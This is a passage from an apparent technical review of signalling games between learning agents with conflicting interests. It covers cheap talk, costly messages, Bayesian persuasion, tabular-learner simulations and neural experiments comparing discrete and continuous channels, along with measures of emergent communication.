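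This scheme works poorly with small vocabularies. If errors produce every symbol equally often, a given reserved symbol receives one error in 64 when there are 64 symbols, but one in three when there are three. With so few symbols, the receiver can no longer fully trust the reserved messages, and the lowest interval no longer absorbs nearly all the errors. The continuous channel is better for both agents in this case.

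The result does not transfer directly to neural networks. In Blume and colleagues' model, an error replaces the message with an unrelated one. A discrete sender that leaves some probability on other symbols makes roughly this kind of error, but a continuous sender's bell-curve noise usually shifts the message only a little. Neural senders also learn how much randomness to keep. Hertel and Smith conclude from the noise results that a sender able to influence the amount of noise will sometimes prefer more.

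### Messages that cost something

In Hertel and Smith's model, sending a message lowers the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on the message, with a minimum of zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Not So Cheap Talk* (Hertel and Smith, 2010), built messages as strings from a finite set of elements, with longer strings lowering the payoff more. If the elements are the ten digits, the sender could write out the truth to any number of decimal places. But in equilibrium it does not, and in many states it sends the empty message, which does not lower its payoff.

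Penalizing the use of a message can correct some of the distortion that a conflict of interest produces. With b = 0.2 and no penalty, the best equilibrium has a cut at 0.1. The upper message covers nine-tenths of all states, so it conveys very little, and the receiver loses 0.0608 on average. If sending the upper message carries a penalty of 0.01, senders just above the old cut stop using it and the cut moves to 0.12. A penalty of 0.02 moves the cut to 0.14. This makes the intervals less unequal and reduces the receiver's average loss to 0.0532, slightly below the 0.0533 that the best possible neutral mediator could achieve without penalties.

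Penalizing a message helps the receiver only if the sender uses that message for high states. With a penalty of 0.01, there is a second equilibrium in which the sender uses the penalized message for low states and the other message for high states. The boundary between low and high states then moves the wrong way, to 0.08, and the receiver's loss rises to 0.0649. Hertel and Smith's model allows both equilibria.

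Unlike a limit on vocabulary, a price changes how the two agents share the benefit. At a price of 0.02, the sender pays in 86 per cent of cases, an average of 0.0172 across all cases. Its total loss, including these payments, rises from 0.1008 to 0.1104, while the receiver's loss falls by 0.0076. The receiver gains less than the sender loses, so the price makes the overall result worse unless someone collects the payments.

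A higher price for the upper message can leave the sender worse off than it would be without communication. With b = 0.2, the sender would lose 0.1233 if it could say nothing and the receiver ignored it. With two messages, its total loss exceeds that amount once the upper message's price exceeds 0.05. The receiver keeps gaining as the price rises beyond this point, because the intervals become more equal. The sender would prefer to be ignored, but as long as the receiver responds to the messages, a sender with a high state does better to pay than to be mistaken for one with a low state. The designer's price schedule therefore produces manipulation as defined here, with the sender as the victim.

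Discreteness is essential to this mechanism. Hertel and Smith argue that if the prices formed a continuum, every costly message would have a slightly cheaper alternative, so no equilibrium could use more than one message. They also consider charging the sender for precision, which leaves a loophole that a price on symbols does not. Suppose the sender names a range that contains the truth and pays less for a wider one. To report 0.315789215, it could name the range from 0.315789215 to 1. This range is cheap because it is wide, but a receiver that knows the trick can read the exact truth from its lower end.

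### A sender that commits in advance

So far the sender has chosen its message after learning the truth. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender announces a rule for choosing messages before learning the truth and cannot depart from it later. A testing agency that publishes its grading standard before it sees any product is in this position. A neural sender is in roughly the same position if its designer fixes its code before the receiver starts to learn, but a sender that learns together with the receiver has no such commitment.

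Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, describe a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. The firm's best rule is to recommend every good project and one bad project in seven. A recommended project is then good with probability exactly 7/8, and investors approve 4/7 of all projects, or about 57 per cent.

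On average, investors gain nothing from this, because the seven good projects in every eight earn them a total of 7 and the eighth loses them 7. They would do equally well by rejecting every project without listening. The firm takes the entire benefit, but investors are no worse off than they would be without communication.

Now suppose the firm may send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it ignores half the projects and makes recommendations on the rest as before, investors approve 2/7 of the total. It does better by giving one verdict on each pair. It recommends a pair if both projects are good, never if both are bad, and one time in six if only one is good. Investors then approve a third of all projects. By basing its messages on many more projects at once, the firm can bring the share close to 52 per cent, which Le Treust and Tomala prove is the maximum.

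The limit reduces the number of approvals the firm gets but does not benefit investors. Under each of these rules, an approved project is good with probability exactly 7/8, so investors still only break even. Noise cannot help either agent find a better persuasion rule here, because a committed sender could already have added any useful randomness itself.

Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, prove that a committed sender never benefits from having fewer messages. They also show that if the sender has k messages, one more can increase its gain, measured from its worst possible outcome, by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can therefore at most triple the gain, while an eleventh can add at most 22 per cent and a sixty-fifth about 3 per cent.

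The effect of a message limit on the receiver depends on the receiver's preferences. In one of Aybas and Turkel's examples, three possible states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The receiver can bet on one of the states or choose a safe option with a payoff of zero. It gains 0.25 from a correct bet and loses 1 from a wrong one, so it bets only if it is at least 80 per cent sure. The sender wants the receiver to bet, no matter on which state.

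With two messages, the sender's best rule makes the receiver exactly 80 per cent sure of the most likely state in 5/8 of cases, and the receiver bets on it. In the other cases, the receiver chooses the safe option. Each bet has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 0.25 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 1, so the two-message limit guarantees that the receiver gains nothing on average. A third message would let the sender induce a bet every time. Revealing the state would then be one of the sender's best rules, and the receiver would earn 0.25. Other rules suit the sender equally well but give the receiver less, so a third message does not guarantee an improvement for the receiver.

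That example is in the June 2026 version of the paper. An earlier version, from January 2024, has an example in which the limit helps. Aybas and Turkel (2024), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, consider an advertiser that knows how well each customer matches its product. The match is bad for 65 per cent of customers, weak for 10 per cent and strong for 25 per cent. Customers do not know which group they belong to. The advertiser wants them to click or to buy, and values both equally.

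With three advertisements, the advertiser aims one at weak matches and one at strong matches. It adds as many badly matched customers to each audience as it can without losing the rest, so a third of each audience is badly matched. The third advertisement goes to the remaining bad matches, who ignore it. The advertiser gets a click or a purchase from 52.5 per cent of customers.

With two advertisements, the advertiser can no longer separate weak matches from strong ones, so it aims one advertisement at both groups to persuade them to buy. Customers buy only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the match is strong. Weak matches already make up most of the remaining third of this audience, so only about 7 per cent of it can be badly matched. The advertiser's success rate falls to 37.5 per cent. Under Aybas and Turkel's payoffs, the customers' average payoff rises from 43.75 to 56.25, compared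 with about 4 if they learned nothing.

This is the clearest theoretical case of a small vocabulary shifting the benefit from sender to receiver, but it depends on specific conditions. The sender must be able to commit itself, and the limit must force the sender to group cases that the receiver does not much need to distinguish, leaving less room for the cases the receiver most wants to avoid. Aybas and Turkel find that the receiver prefers the smaller vocabulary only if it gains enough from learning about the weak and strong matches. If the two agents had identical preferences, the receiver would never want to limit the sender.

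## Simulations of simple learners with conflicting interests

Equilibrium theory identifies codes that neither agent would want to abandon, but it does not establish that agents who start with meaningless symbols would find such a code or keep it. Economists, biologists and philosophers have tested whether simulated learners do, using learners simple enough that their behaviour can be compared directly with the equilibria.

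### Learning from a table

The simplest such learner keeps a table. The sender's table has a row for each state and a column for each message, and each cell holds an estimate of the payoff from sending that message in that state. The receiver has a similar table of messages and actions. After each round, the learner adjusts only the cell it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α (payoff − old estimate).

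If α is 0.1, the old estimate is −0.05 and the payoff is −0.01, the new estimate is −0.046. Like a sender trained with REINFORCE, this learner sees its own payoffs but not the other agent's internal workings.

Like the neural senders, the learner chooses its messages partly at random. Under the usual rule, softmax, it chooses each message with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ is called the temperature. With two messages whose estimates are −0.01 and −0.05, it picks the better one 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and 98 per cent of the time at 0.01.

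A table needs a finite list of messages, so these simulations all use discrete channels. They can show whether symbols stay informative when interests conflict, but not whether real-valued messages would do worse.

### Learners that settle

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two table-based learners play Crawford and Sobel's game on a grid. The truth is one of six values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions in steps of 0.1. The temperature falls steadily towards zero, so the learners gradually stop experimenting, and a run typically ends within a million rounds. The learners keep no record of past rounds except their tables, so they cannot use threats or build reputations. Condorelli and Furlan ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

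On this grid, the half-step condition permits complete honesty up to a bias of 0.1. Applying the same reasoning to groups of states gives the best equilibrium at higher biases:

| Bias b | How the best equilibrium groups the states | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Each state separately | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | {0}, {0.2, 0.4}, {0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.0167 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | {0, 0.2}, {0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.0367 |
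| 0.2 to 0.3 | {0}, {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.0667 |
| Above 0.3 | All together (babbling) | 0.1167 |

Every run settled, and most settled on an equilibrium. The exceptions clustered around the bias at which full honesty stops being an equilibrium and the bias at which babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response.

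The sender revealed less as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the second best, which becomes the best at a somewhat higher bias. Both agents therefore did better than under babbling whenever an informative equilibrium existed.

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the learners drop to the second-best equilibrium when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two. On average, though, the sender's preference for the better equilibrium does not weaken as the bias rises, because its loss exceeds the receiver's by b² in both equilibria. The sender's incentive to be honest weakens only in particular states. For example, with three groups and a bias of 0.14, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.14. The honest message leads to an action of 0 and the next message up leads to 0.3, so honesty reduces the sender's loss by only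 0.006. A learner that is still experimenting can easily miss a difference that small.

The results at low bias are less favourable to symbols. In theory, a discrete truth allows perfect honesty up to a bias of about 0.1, but the learners were perfectly honest only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already fallen to three groups, the best possible outcome just above that limit. They came closer to the best equilibrium when Condorelli and Furlan let them experiment for longer.

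### A receiver that lost by listening

In one variant, low states were more common than high ones, with the lowest six times as likely as the highest. The receiver got a lower payoff than it would have under babbling, and the sender got a higher one. This is manipulation in the strict sense, and it happened through a discrete channel.

Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for why the sender gained and the receiver lost. They suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from. The sender could then have gained because the receiver happened to pick the action the sender preferred. But such ties can't explain the receiver's loss, because equally good actions give it the same payoff. A receiver that responds optimally can't lose on average by listening, so these receivers must still have been making mistakes when they stopped experimenting. The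 loss was probably small, because Condorelli and Furlan also report that learners ended close to equilibrium in their variants of the game.

### Changing the number of symbols

Condorelli and Furlan also gave the sender nine messages or three instead of six. With nine, the learners took longer but reached much the same outcome, because the sender learned to avoid the messages it didn't need.

When the bias is above 0.1, the best equilibrium needs at most three messages, and the outcomes were as before, but with less noise because the agents had less to learn. At lower biases, where the limit does restrict the agents, they tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium possible with three messages, which groups the states in pairs and gives the receiver a loss of 0.01.

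With almost no conflict, the limit therefore hurts both agents, since six messages would have let them communicate perfectly. But between biases of about 0.05 and 0.1, learners with six messages were already dividing the states into groups of one, two and three, which gave the receiver a loss of 0.0167. If learners with three messages reliably found the pairs, both agents would have been slightly better off with the smaller vocabulary. Condorelli and Furlan do not draw this conclusion. The benefit would come from easier learning, since six messages also allowed an equilibrium with no loss.

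Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, simulated populations of 100 speakers and 100 listeners in which successful individuals left more offspring. The offspring copied their parents' use of words imperfectly, and a few adopted a random code. There were three states, three words and five actions, and every simulation began with a perfectly informative language. Speakers tended to keep all three words when the average gap between the actions they and the listeners wanted was at most 1/12. They tended to use two words when it was between 1/6 and 1/3, and one when it was larger.

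The meanings of the words also kept changing. Speakers used words for intense states to describe milder ones, listeners discounted those words, and speakers then switched to other words. Words swapped meanings more often when the conflict of interest was greater.

Krieger also tested adding a new word every 500 generations. Listeners at first gave each new word the strongest possible response. Speakers with two words remained the most successful when random changes of code were rare, but speakers who used every available word did at least as well when changes were common. When changes were common, listeners' interpretations shifted so quickly that a speaker who dropped a word might miss a strong response from some of them.

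Krieger points out that speakers have more opportunity to mislead if new words appear faster than listeners learn to ignore them. A fixed list of symbols would prevent this. However, the risk comes from listeners trusting unfamiliar words. Krieger also compares speakers with one another, so the comparison does not show whether listeners did worse than they would have without communication.

### Learners that never settle

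Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the learning sender but replaced the receiver with one that always responds optimally to the sender's current code. Their example is a platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to many hosts using an algorithm that no single host can influence. There are 21 states and 21 messages, and the sender never stops experimenting, choosing about one message in a thousand completely at random.

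Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender's code settles, it must do so close to an equilibrium. They also prove that no equilibrium is stable once the bias exceeds half a step (0.025 here). Above that bias, the sender's code must therefore keep changing forever.

An example with b = 0.2 shows why. In the best equilibrium, the sender uses one symbol for the three lowest states and another for the remaining eighteen, and the receiver responds with 0.05 and 0.575. If the sender emits a third symbol only by accident, and accidents can happen in any state, the receiver responds to it with the overall average, 0.5. That is the ideal response for a sender in state 0.3, which has been getting 0.575. The sender eventually tries the third symbol in that state, earns more and keeps using it.

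The sender could use the spare symbols as synonyms, but this is unstable too. If the sender happens to use one synonym slightly more often in the higher states of a group, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. The sender then favors that symbol more in those states, and the difference grows until the symbols are no longer synonyms.

In simulations that Calvano and colleagues ran with b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the highest states share one or more stable symbols. Below them, the symbols distinguish nearly every state at any given moment, but they rotate in a pattern that Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator".

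With b = 0.1, the rotation works roughly as follows. Suppose each low state has its own symbol. A sender in state 0.1 wants an action of 0.2, so it learns to send the symbol for 0.2. Senders in both states now use that symbol, so the receiver lowers its response to about 0.15. That is even further from the 0.3 that a sender in state 0.2 wants, so that sender moves to a higher symbol.

Senders in the lowest state start imitating a higher state too, so nobody uses their old symbol except by accident. The receiver starts to answer that symbol with an action of about 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 wants this action, so it adopts the abandoned symbol and separates itself from the senders in lower states who had been imitating it. The symbol now means roughly 0.4, senders in lower states begin to imitate it, and the process continues.

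A symbol can jump from the bottom of the range to the middle because the receiver interprets each symbol separately. A neural receiver of real numbers treats neighbouring messages similarly, so the meaning of one message could not easily change without affecting those around it. Simulations with a tabular receiver cannot show whether a similar cycle would arise with a neural one.

Both agents did better on average in these cycles than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, at both levels of bias. A sender that never reaches equilibrium can convey more than Crawford and Sobel's limit on the number of intervals allows. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes that limit as "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed", which is correct only for agents in equilibrium.

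The sender gains even though its exaggerations keep failing. As in equilibrium, it benefits only because the receiver is better informed, and both improve by the same amount. Because the receiver always knows the current code, the design rules out manipulation. The simulations are good evidence that symbols can stay informative, but they do not test whether symbols protect a receiver that can be fooled.

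### Why one pair settles and the other does not

Condorelli and Furlan's learners also settled at biases well above half a step, so the size of the conflict does not explain the different results. Two other differences between the studies probably explain them.

In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, experimentation dies out. After the sender drops a symbol, it eventually stops sending it even by accident, so the receiver's response to it no longer changes. If that response gives the sender no reason to use the symbol again, the code remains stable. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sender never stops sending unused symbols by accident, so they all remain available.

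The receivers also differ. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learns from its own payoffs, at the same rate as the sender, and may end up with almost any response to a symbol it rarely sees. Calvano and colleagues' receiver always works out the correct response, which is close to 0.5 for an accidental symbol. That response suits a sender somewhat below the middle. Neither study changed one of these features while holding the other fixed, so their separate effects are unknown.

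More experimentation brought Condorelli and Furlan's learners closer to the best equilibrium, but its effect in Calvano and colleagues' simulations depended on whether the agents' interests conflicted. Reducing the temperature very slowly, which prolongs exploration, nearly always led to full honesty when the agents had identical interests, but eventually lowered the sender's payoff when their interests conflicted. A designer who does not know whether there is a conflict therefore cannot simply let the agents explore for as long as possible.

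Calvano and colleagues extend their proofs to a receiver that learns gradually, provided it adjusts much faster than the sender. They conjecture, but did not simulate, that communication would be less informative if the sender adjusted much faster than the receiver. The sender would adapt to outdated responses and overcorrect, and the cycle might widen or collapse into babbling. A slow receiver is also the most exposed to manipulation.

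They also conjecture that a patient receiver could train a sender that takes future rewards into account. By punishing the sender for using unwanted messages, the receiver could eventually impose its preferred code, which would give it the advantage.

### Sharper conflicts

In all these games, the two agents want actions that differ by a limited amount. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, instead generated games with random payoffs, each with three states, three messages and three actions. They measured common interest by how often the sender and receiver rank two actions the same way, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

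Martínez and Godfrey-Smith simulated populations in which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average. They ran 1,500 games at each of ten levels of common interest, with 1,000 random starting points for each game. Communication became steadily more likely as common interest rose. It was very rare with no common interest, but it did occur. They counted anything above a thousandth of a bit as communication, so some of these cases may involve very little information.

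*Communication and Common Interest*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, showed that informative signalling can be an equilibrium even when the agents rank the actions in opposite order in every state. But such games need not be zero-sum, because rankings ignore how strongly an agent prefers one action to another. The paper does not make the same claim for zero-sum games.

Honest signalling can also be common when it is not an equilibrium. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) discusses a game in which the state is high 40 per cent of the time and low otherwise. The receiver wants its action to match the state, while the sender always prefers the high action. In every equilibrium, the messages are uninformative and the receiver always chooses the low action. Yet a small population whose members played both roles and mostly copied successful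 strategies spent 57 per cent of its time signalling perfectly and 19 per cent in equilibrium.

The sender earns 0.48 on average when the receiver ignores it, 0.88 when it is honest and believed, and 1 when it lies and is believed. It gains 0.40 by going from being ignored to being honest and believed, but only another 0.12 by then lying, so small populations make the first change more readily than the second. Lying still happens, and a receiver that believes the lies is right only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it ignored them. In larger populations, chance matters less and honest signalling takes up a smaller share of the time.

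The philosopher Elliott Wagner, a co-author of that paper, had examined completely opposed interests in 2012. In such a game no equilibrium is informative, because any information that helps the receiver harms the sender. But Huttegger and colleagues report that the populations need not reach equilibrium. Their behavior can keep changing without ever settling or exactly repeating, and meanwhile the signals carry varying amounts of information.

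Suppose receivers want to guess which way a coin has landed and senders want them to guess wrong. If senders happen to use symbol A more often for heads, receivers learn to guess heads when they see A. Senders then do better by using A for tails, and until receivers catch up, they usually guess wrong when they see A. A carries information throughout, because anyone who knew its current use could guess better than chance.

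The fact that signals carry information therefore doesn't show that the receiver is safe. When interests are completely opposed, any gain for one agent over the no-communication baseline is a loss for the other, so if the signals change their average payoffs, one of the two is being manipulated.

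## A direct comparison of discrete and continuous messages in neural networks

Learners that keep tables can use only a finite list of messages, but neural networks can send either discrete symbols or real numbers. To compare the two, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained neural networks in a game whose conflict of interest can range from none to total.

Noukhovitch and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much conflict of interest ordinary learning methods could tolerate, and the comparison of discrete and continuous messages was secondary. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had found that self-interested agents could negotiate fairly when the game gave the messages a meaning, but could not make effective use of messages that began without one. Agents that cared about each other's rewards did learn to use such messages. Other researchers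 treated the self-interested agents' failure as a general fact. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) wrote that self-interested agents do not learn to use cheap talk effectively. They cited Crawford and Sobel in support, who had actually shown that a moderate conflict of interest leaves room for some communication.

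### The circular game

The sender and the receiver each have a target, which is a direction on a circle. The sender's target, T_S, is equally likely to be any angle, and the receiver's target lies b degrees further round:

T_R = T_S + b.

The sender sees its own target and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an angle a. Each agent's loss is the angle between a and its own target, measured the short way round, so it never exceeds 180°.

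Suppose b is 120° and the sender's target is at 40°, which puts the receiver's target at 160°. If the receiver chooses 100°, each agent loses 60°. If it chooses 160°, the sender loses 120° and the receiver loses nothing. If it chooses 280°, both lose 120°.

A receiver that learns nothing from the messages can only pick an arbitrary angle. The distance from that angle to a random target is equally likely to be anything between 0° and 180°, so each agent's expected loss is 90°. This no-communication baseline is the same for both agents at every b.

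The two losses add up to b when the receiver's choice falls on the shorter arc between the two targets, and to more when it falls anywhere else. Communication can therefore reduce the total from 180° to b at best. At b = 0° the agents share a goal and the total can fall to zero. At b = 180° the targets are opposite each other, the total is always 180°, and whatever one agent gains the other loses. In between, the range of choices that leaves both agents better off than they would be without communicating is 180° − b wide, so it shrinks steadily as the conflict grows.

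### What equilibrium theory predicts on a circle

Crawford and Sobel's partition equilibria depend on the line having two ends. Suppose the sender divided a circle into arcs and reported only which arc its target was in. The receiver would respond with the midpoint of that arc plus b. A sender whose target lay on a boundary would have to be indifferent between the responses on either side, so by the same algebra as before, each arc would have to be 4b shorter than the one before it. This is impossible on a circle, because the arcs would have to keep shrinking all the way around and still return to the length of the first.

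No such division exists for any b above zero. If the receiver gives one definite response to each message, as these networks do, the only equilibrium is babbling. This holds for both symbols and real numbers, so equilibrium theory predicts no difference between the two channels and no useful communication in either, even at b = 30°.

Any communication between the agents must therefore rely on codes that one of them has a reason to change, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. Suppose b is 60° and the receiver has learned to answer every symbol with its own target. When the sender's target is 100°, the receiver chooses 160°. The sender would do better to send the symbol it has been using for 40°, which the receiver answers with 100°. If the sender makes the same switch all round the circle, the receiver has to relearn every symbol, and the code can go on rotating. The agent that has adapted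 more recently has the advantage, so a fair division could simply mean that the two agents are adapting at similar speeds.

### The networks and the search

Both agents were small neural networks. The sender learned by REINFORCE and the receiver by gradient descent on its own loss. Because that loss is a known function of the angle the receiver chooses, the training program can calculate which way to adjust each of its weights.

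No gradients passed from the receiver to the sender, but the two agents still learned from different information. After a poor outcome, the receiver's update contains the direction of its error, while the sender has to find a better message by trial and error. The receiver should therefore usually adapt faster, whether messages are discrete or continuous.

The discrete sender chose from a vocabulary of 64, 128 or 256 symbols. If the sender used 64 symbols evenly, each would cover an arc of about 5.6°, so a receiver that decoded them perfectly would miss its own target by only 1.4° on average.

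This kind of learning is sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Noukhovitch and colleagues drew 100 random combinations for each case and trained each combination from five random starting points. Their published code lists six values of b for comparing channels, from 0° to 150° in steps of 30°. With two channels, that makes 6,000 training runs.

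One set of graphs shows the best combination found at each b, which indicates what each channel can achieve after careful tuning. Another set plots the sender's loss against the receiver's for all 100 combinations, which gives a better idea of what a designer would get without knowing in advance which settings work.

### Results with symbols

With discrete messages, the total loss rose as the targets moved apart, and useful communication disappeared at about 120°. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe communication as "proportional to cooperation".

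Two self-interested networks, trained with a standard algorithm, developed a code that helped both of them over a wide range of partial conflict. This result contradicts the general conclusion that others had drawn from the negotiation experiments. The networks also communicated better than equilibrium theory allows, since the only equilibrium at any of the non-zero biases is babbling.

Communication fails at a bias of about 120°, even though both agents could still benefit from it. A receiver that chose the midpoint between the targets would reduce both losses from 90° to 60°, but the agents mostly failed to achieve this gain. The exact point at which communication fails is uncertain because the values of b are 30° apart.

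### Results with real numbers

The continuous channel carried more information, but at 120° and 150° only the receiver benefited. It found its own target, and the sender did worse than if it had conveyed nothing.

In this experiment, the receiver therefore manipulated the sender. The sender revealed its target too accurately, and the receiver went to its own target, having learned where that lay relative to the sender's. The basic argument for symbols is instead about a speaker deceiving a listener, which is how people usually picture manipulation. The experiment is closer to the case in which Rayco learns which task is worth doing and hires Sally for less. Noukhovitch (2019), in the blog post *Emergent Communication*, also calls manipulation "cue-reading". For example, a mosquito reads a cue when it finds people by the carbon dioxide they breathe out, and the people gain nothing from it.

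The experiment does not test whether discrete symbols stop a sender from slightly distorting the truth. If anything, a real-valued message should have helped this sender, because it could have adjusted its reports gradually until the receiver's choices came closer to the sender's own target.

The sender could also easily have brought its average loss back to 90° by ignoring its target and sending the same message every time. The receiver's choice would then have been unrelated to the target, however it interpreted the message. In Wolitzky's example of a sender that always wants the same action, the sender could lose by talking even though both players reasoned correctly. That cannot happen on the circle, so a sender that keeps losing 120° is failing to learn something that would help it, just as a receiver that keeps believing lies is.

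### Unfair but not manipulated

If the receiver extracts all the sender's information and hits its own target exactly, the sender loses b. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether b exceeds the 90° the sender would have lost anyway.

| b | Each agent's loss if they share equally | Sender's loss if the receiver reaches its own target | Sender compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
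| 30° | 15° | 30° | 60° better |
| 60° | 30° | 60° | 30° better |
| 90° | 45° | 90° | No difference |
| 120° | 60° | 120° | 30° worse |
| 150° | 75° | 150° | 60° worse |

At b = 60°, a receiver that always reaches its target gets three-quarters of the total improvement, since its loss falls by 90° and the sender's by only 30°. The sender still does better than it would without communication. The same is true for any b below 90°, so even when the receiver always reaches its target, the outcome is one-sided but not manipulation.

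Complete extraction can harm the sender at only two of the six biases compared, 120° and 150°. At those biases, the discrete channel had more or less stopped carrying anything useful. Where real numbers led to manipulation, the best runs with symbols mostly left both agents near the baseline. The sender was safer with symbols because the receiver learned little from them, and a designer could have made the sender equally safe by removing the channel.

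Equal losses alone do not show that communication is fair. Losses of 90° and 90° are equal, as are losses of 60° and 60°, but only the second pair shows agents with conflicting interests communicating to their mutual benefit. The comparison at high bias is therefore weak evidence that symbols make communication fairer, and rather better evidence that, in this set-up, they make it stop sooner.

### Why the total loss hides exploitation

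Researchers who study cooperative agents normally judge a code by the total reward. This measure works badly on the circle because it ignores how the loss is divided between the agents. At b = 120°, losses of 120° and 0° have the same total as losses of 60° and 60°, so a designer who minimized the total would have no reason to prefer the fair result. The designer would also rank the continuous channel, where the receiver lost nothing, above a discrete channel where the agents had stopped communicating and lost a total of 180°.

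Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore also added up the squares of the losses, which penalises a large loss to one agent more than two moderate ones:

120² + 0² = 14,400, whereas 60² + 60² = 7,200.

The even split now scores twice as well. For a given total loss, the sum of squares is lowest when the losses are equal, so minimizing it is a sensible way to look for fair codes.

The sum of the agents' squared losses is a less reliable way to detect manipulation. Under silence, when neither agent learns anything, each agent's average loss is 90°, and the squares add up to 16,200. (Squaring the loss in each case before averaging gives 21,600, because some losses are much larger than 90°.) By either calculation, the outcome at b = 120° scores better than silence, even though the exploited sender would have a lower loss under silence. At b = 150°, complete extraction scores 22,500, which is worse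 than silence. Only comparing each agent's own loss with 90° identifies manipulation correctly at every bias.

Averaging can also hide exploitation. In the hyperparameter search, each combination's score is a mean over five runs. If the receiver took everything in some runs and the sender took everything in others, their average losses could be similar even though no single run was fair. This is a reason to check individual runs, whatever the measure, before concluding that a channel produces fair outcomes.

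### Why measures of influence do not help

A rise in reward is a crude sign of communication, and researchers have looked for more precise ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) divide the existing measures into two groups. Measures of positive signalling detect whether an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does. Measures of positive listening detect whether a message changes what the other agent does.

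Experiments by Lowe and colleagues show why the distinction is needed. Two agents saw a table of payoffs that changed at random each round, exchanged symbols and then acted. One agent's symbols came to predict its next action, which looks like an announcement of its intentions. Speaker consistency, a measure of this relationship, was 0.202 in the smallest games. It was still 0.198 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that nothing an agent sent could affect the other agent.

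The relationship between messages and actions was a by-product of the design. Each agent produced both from the same internal layers of its network, which had learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, the score dropped to 0.028.

In the circular game, the sender only sends messages and the receiver sees only those messages, so this artefact cannot arise. If the receiver's loss falls below 90°, the receiver must be using information from the messages.

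For positive listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of the other agent's actions change. The measure is the mutual information between message and action:

Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)],

summed over all messages m and actions a. It is zero if the action is equally likely whatever the message, and it grows as the action depends more closely on what the agent hears. In the payoff games it revealed what speaker consistency had missed. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest, changing the message had almost no effect.

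As a test of whether anyone is listening, this is a clear improvement. As a test for exploitation it is useless, because it measures how much the action depends on the message and takes no account of whose target the action is near. One can show this exactly on the circle. Take a code in which 64 symbols each cover an equal arc, let b be 120°, and compare three receivers that respond to the same symbols in different ways:

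| The receiver's response to each symbol | Influence of the message | Sender's average loss | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own target | 6 bits | 120° | 1.4° |
| Midway between the targets | 6 bits | 60° | 60° |
| The sender's target | 6 bits | 1.4° | 120° |

Rotating all of one receiver's responses by the same angle turns it into another of these receivers. Rotation does not change the dependence between symbols and responses, so no measure of that dependence can distinguish an exploited sender from a fair exchange or from an exploited receiver.

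Jaques and colleagues used influence as a training goal. In their games, several agents gather apples from a shared supply, and each does better in the short run by taking more than its share or leaving the work to the others. An agent that sent discrete symbols earned a larger bonus the more each symbol shifted the other agents' choices. Groups trained with this bonus learned faster and collected more in total for most of training.

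They acknowledge that an agent's physical actions might influence others in an uncooperative way, but argue that influence through messages avoids this problem. A listener can ignore any message, and because it learns only from its own reward in the game, it will respond only if doing so helps it. They also found that agents more influenced by messages tended to receive more reward.

The argument covers only the receiver, and shows that it is safe only once it has adjusted to the sender's current behaviour. With complete extraction on the circle, the receiver responds strongly to the messages and benefits from doing so. The correlation that Jaques and colleagues report would therefore appear there too, even though the sender loses 30° or 60° more than it would by staying silent.

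Rewarding the sender for influence could make this worse. In one of the two apple games, the best results came from training the message output on influence alone, with no weight on the speaker's own harvest. This did no obvious harm in games where the agents have much to gain from coordinating. On the circle at b = 150°, a sender trained the same way would be rewarded for revealing its target as clearly as possible, even when the receiver used the information against it.

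Lowe and colleagues recommend always measuring how adding a channel changes reward, and regard an increase as strong evidence of communication. The test does establish that information is getting through. But in a note to a blog post, Noukhovitch writes that what holds for cooperative games is "not so clear in competitive games", since one agent may be gaining at the other's expense. Neither the total reward nor one agent's reward is enough to show whether this is happening, so both agents' rewards have to be compared with what they would earn without communicating. On the circle, this baseline is known exactly and can simply be subtracted from each agent's reward. In more complicated environments, a researcher would have to estimate it by training a separate pair of agents without the channel or with scrambled messages.

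### How the claim changed between draft and publication

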